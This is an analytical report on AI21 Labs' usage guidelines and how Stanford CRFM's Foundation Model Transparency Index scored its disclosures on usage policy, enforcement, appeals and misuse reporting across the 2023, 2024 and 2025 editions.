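In their joint statement of June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 recommended that developers build systems to enforce their usage guidelines. They listed rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before production, and monitoring for unusual activity as possible measures. Because approval was only one option, AI21 could stop requiring it without contradicting the statement.

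AI21's page meets most of the recommendations on what usage rules should prohibit. It doesn't mention astroturfing, but its bans on spam and misinformation would cover many astroturfing campaigns.

The page does not follow one of the three companies' recommendations, which was to specify areas in which the use of language models "requires extra scrutiny". The developer of a tutoring application for children therefore has to meet the same conditions as the developer of a tool that generates names for paint colours.

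The page also contains little about enforcement. AI21 mentions its right to limit or suspend access, but not how it detects violations. It mentions monitoring only in its terms. The documentation had a page on rate limits in August 2024, but this is weak evidence of enforcement. Companies also use such limits to protect their servers from overload. AI21 later gave Stanford's researchers more detail.

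Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the joint statement. Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre that publishes the transparency index, called it a first step and wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help develop the norms. The recommendations are voluntary and don't include reporting on enforcement, so AI21 could follow all of them without publishing how many customers it had suspended.

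## How Stanford's index scored the policy

Most of what AI21 has made public about enforcing its guidelines comes from its answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads the index, which measures how much developers disclose about their main AI models. On usage policy, AI21 scored one point out of five in October 2023 and all five in May 2024. Both editions assessed Jurassic-2, and three of the four extra points came from one paragraph that AI21 wrote for the researchers.

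### How the index works

Each edition of the index has 100 indicators, which are questions worth one point each. In 2023 and 2024, 32 concerned the resources that go into a model, such as data and labour, 33 concerned the model itself, and 35 concerned its distribution and use. Five of those 35 covered usage policy. The researchers give no partial credit, so a company that barely meets a criterion scores the same as one that publishes far more.

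The first edition of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored companies only on information they had made public by 15 September 2023. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed in 85.2% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. All ten replied, and all but AI21 and Google disputed particular scores, which raised those eight companies' totals by an average of 1.25 points.

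*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), the second edition, kept the indicators and criteria but asked companies to report on each indicator themselves. The researchers wanted to avoid missing information in their own searches and to give companies an opportunity to disclose more. They contacted 19 companies, and 14 took part. After seeing their initial scores, the companies could add information over several weeks of emails and video calls. They each disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators.

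*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index's third edition, rewrote the indicators and gave an example of a satisfactory answer for each. It scored 13 companies. AI21 was one of seven that prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

### AI21's scores

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
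| Model assessed | Jurassic-2 | Jurassic-2 | Jamba 1.6 |
| AI21's overall score | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Number of companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The next table shows the indicators most relevant to the guidelines. A dash means the edition had no such indicator. The researchers scored responsible-use documentation in all three editions, but in the first two they counted it separately from the five points for usage policy.

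| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How the company enforces its policy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether users receive reasons for enforcement | 0 | 1 | – |
| How users can appeal | 0 | 1 | – |
| Enforcement statistics | – | – | 0 |
| Regional differences in policy | – | – | 1 |
| Responsible-use documentation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

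AI21 earned one usage-policy point in 2023, for disclosing permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. All ten companies earned that point. AI21, Hugging Face and Amazon shared the lowest usage-policy score, 20%, while the average was 44%.

In 2024 AI21 gained the point on users by telling the researchers that its terms and guidelines contained all its restrictions on users. Stanford CRFM did not count this as a new disclosure, so AI21 earned the point by referring to documents that were already public. The average score for usage policy rose to 57% that year. Bommasani and colleagues called such disclosure "a relatively light lift", because a company only has to state whether it has a policy and how it enforces it.

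AI21's score fell from 75 in 2024 to 66 in 2025, but the questions had changed, so the fall does not show that it became less open. On user feedback, for example, AI21 gave similar answers in both years, saying that people could rate responses in Studio, send an email or write on its Discord server. In 2024 it earned two points for this, one for having a feedback channel and one for providing a summary, even a vague one, of the feedback or of its response. The 2025 edition combined these into one indicator with a stricter test, and AI21 scored no points on it because it did not summarise the feedback.

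Wan and colleagues nevertheless treat the fall in the average score as a decline in transparency, though stricter questions may explain part of the fall. Their better evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21, for instance, gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although the later report covered a different model.

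Comparing AI21 with each edition's average is somewhat safer. AI21 scored 12 points below the average in 2023, 17 above in 2024 and 25 above in 2025. But the group of companies also changed each time, so even this comparison is rough.

### Enforcement and appeals in the 2024 report

Stanford CRFM's 2024 report on Jurassic-2 contains AI21's fullest account of how it handles violations. AI21 said it monitors its systems with automated detection and human auditing. It tells the account owner about a violation and may issue a warning, require changes or suspend the account. The owner can ask for the reasons, dispute the violation, or ask for a chance to correct the problem and present a plan to prevent another one. AI21 also uses examples of violations to improve its models' behaviour.

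Suppose AI21 suspended the property company from the earlier example for posting listings automatically. Under this procedure, the company could ask for an explanation and propose that an agent check each future listing. AI21 did not give any deadlines, say who decides a dispute, or say whether an account stays suspended in the meantime.

Neither the guidelines nor the terms promise this procedure, so the company could quote AI21's statement in a complaint but probably could not enforce it under its contract. A customer that depends on Studio should ask AI21 to include the procedure in its order.

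AI21 used the same paragraph, with small variations, to answer six indicators. Three were about usage policy. On the other three, the paragraph earned points for how AI21 enforces its standards for model behaviour, monitors use of the model, and offers redress for harm. On redress, AI21 added that it had no mechanism beyond this procedure and its existing policies. The procedure is for account owners whom AI21 suspects of a violation, so it would not help a tenant wrongly rejected by a customer's tool.

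### The 2025 answers

Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* credits AI21 with five of the six indicators on responsible and acceptable use for Jamba 1.6. AI21 earned the documentation point with a link to the Responsible Use page, and the point on regional differences by stating that its policy is the same everywhere it does business. It also said that users must be at least 18 and accept its terms, and that it excludes people and organisations subject to certain US trade restrictions.

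AI21's answer on enforcement matches the example answer printed with the indicator word for word. It describes automated checks combined with human review for severe or repeated violations, and warnings or suspensions "after repeat violations".

The answer could still be true despite the match, since AI21 had already described automated detection, human auditing, warnings and suspensions in a longer statement in 2024. But customers learn little about AI21 from a sentence that could apply to almost any developer. The sentence could also mislead them, because the terms allow AI21 to suspend a customer after a single breach.

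The 2025 edition had no indicator for reasons or disputes, and the 2025 answer mentions neither. The omission is therefore not evidence that AI21 abolished the 2024 procedure, but customers have no later statement in the index that confirms or withdraws it.

AI21's answer on permitted, restricted and prohibited uses also partly follows the printed example. Both list adult or violent content that "requires caution or additional review" as a restricted use. The guidelines contain no such category and no review procedure, so the developer of an adult fiction application would not know from them what to submit or to whom.

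AI21 did not need this category to earn the point, because the criterion requires a rough description of only two of the three types of use and AI21 also described permitted and prohibited uses. For the prohibited uses, it mostly repeated the list in clause 4.2(o) of its terms. It did not mention the guidelines' rules on automatic posting, automated decisions or profiling, so a developer cannot rely on the published answer in place of the guidelines.

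The indicator covers a model's five main distribution channels. AI21 gave one list of uses for all of them, including Hugging Face, where people download the Jamba weights under a licence that has no such list. The answer therefore suggests that the restrictions apply even where the contract doesn't include them.

AI21 scored nothing for enforcement statistics. It said it discusses concerns directly with developers and enforces its policies but does not publish violations, so outsiders cannot tell how many customers it has suspended.

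### Reporting misuse

AI21 also earned a point in 2025 for explaining how to report misuse of its model. Users and researchers can write to safety@ai21.com, the address that AI21 removed from the guidelines, or use its trust website. AI21 promises to acknowledge a report within 72 hours and does not publish the results.

Someone who finds an abusive property listing could use this route if they suspected the agent had used Jamba. However, AI21 commits only to acknowledging the report, not to finishing an investigation by a certain date or telling the person what it decided.

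### The code of conduct for models

The index has separate indicators for a model behaviour policy, which covers what the model should or should not write. AI21 scored none of the three points for this in 2023 and all three in 2024, when it described training Jurassic-2 to refuse malicious prompts. It reported that the model refused 98% of the most severe test prompts, such as a request for help in persuading others that the Holocaust never happened, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In 2025 AI21 referred the researchers to its AI code of conduct, which includes a list of prohibited model behaviours. The code sets standards for the models, but the guidelines bind customers, so a customer whose bot posts harmless text to a public site without a human check could break the guidelines even if the text follows the code.

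### What a point means

A point for usage policy means that a company disclosed something about its policy, not that the policy is strict or that the company applies it. Under the 2024 criteria, a company could earn the enforcement point by saying that it did not enforce its policy, and the point on reasons by saying that it gave no reasons. To earn the appeals point, however, the company had to provide a way to appeal.

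Under the 2025 criteria, even a company that says it does not enforce its policy can earn the points for both enforcement process and enforcement statistics. AI21 said that it enforces its policy but publishes no figures, so it earned only the point for enforcement process.

This approach also earned AI21 four points in 2025 for stating that it had no bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who find flaws), no formal policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, no formal legal protection for good-faith safety researchers, and no formal whistleblower policy. These answers can help researchers decide whether to test Jamba, but they do not describe safeguards.

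*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers chose to score disclosure, so a developer that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour earns the point on wages, while one that secretly pays 20 dollars does not. They argued that disclosure is a first step because it lets others assess whether a company's practices are responsible. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

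Bommasani and colleagues also argued that outside researchers face less legal uncertainty when testing a company's models for safety if they know what the company forbids and how it responds to violations. The index requires explicit statements so that other people can repeat the scoring without guessing what a company meant.

The researchers acknowledged that under this approach companies could raise their scores by announcing that they do not share certain information, or by adding minor details on easy indicators. In 2023, the researchers also usually rounded up when an answer deserved about half a point. They recommended using the index alongside other measures of a company's conduct.

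It is still reasonable to give a point for admitting that a safeguard does not exist. A customer who knows there is no appeals route can arrange a backup supplier, while one who isn't told may find out only after a suspension. But the total score combines these admissions with descriptions of real safeguards, so customers who want to know how AI21 treats violations will learn more from its answers than from the total.

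AI21 Labs made a stronger claim in its own post about the 2024 result, listing "clear and enforceable usage policies" among the areas in which it had particularly excelled. The contract makes the policies enforceable, but the researchers did not test whether the rules were clear, and at least one rule, the ban on gambling, is unclear.

The score does support the narrower claim that AI21 disclosed more than most of its competitors, since it ranked among the top three of 14 companies in 2024. AI21 attributed its openness to requests from business customers, and some developers also told Bommasani and colleagues that customers' requests had led them to take part. In the same post, AI21 promoted a newer model, Jamba-Instruct, but acknowledged that the researchers had assessed only Jurassic-2.
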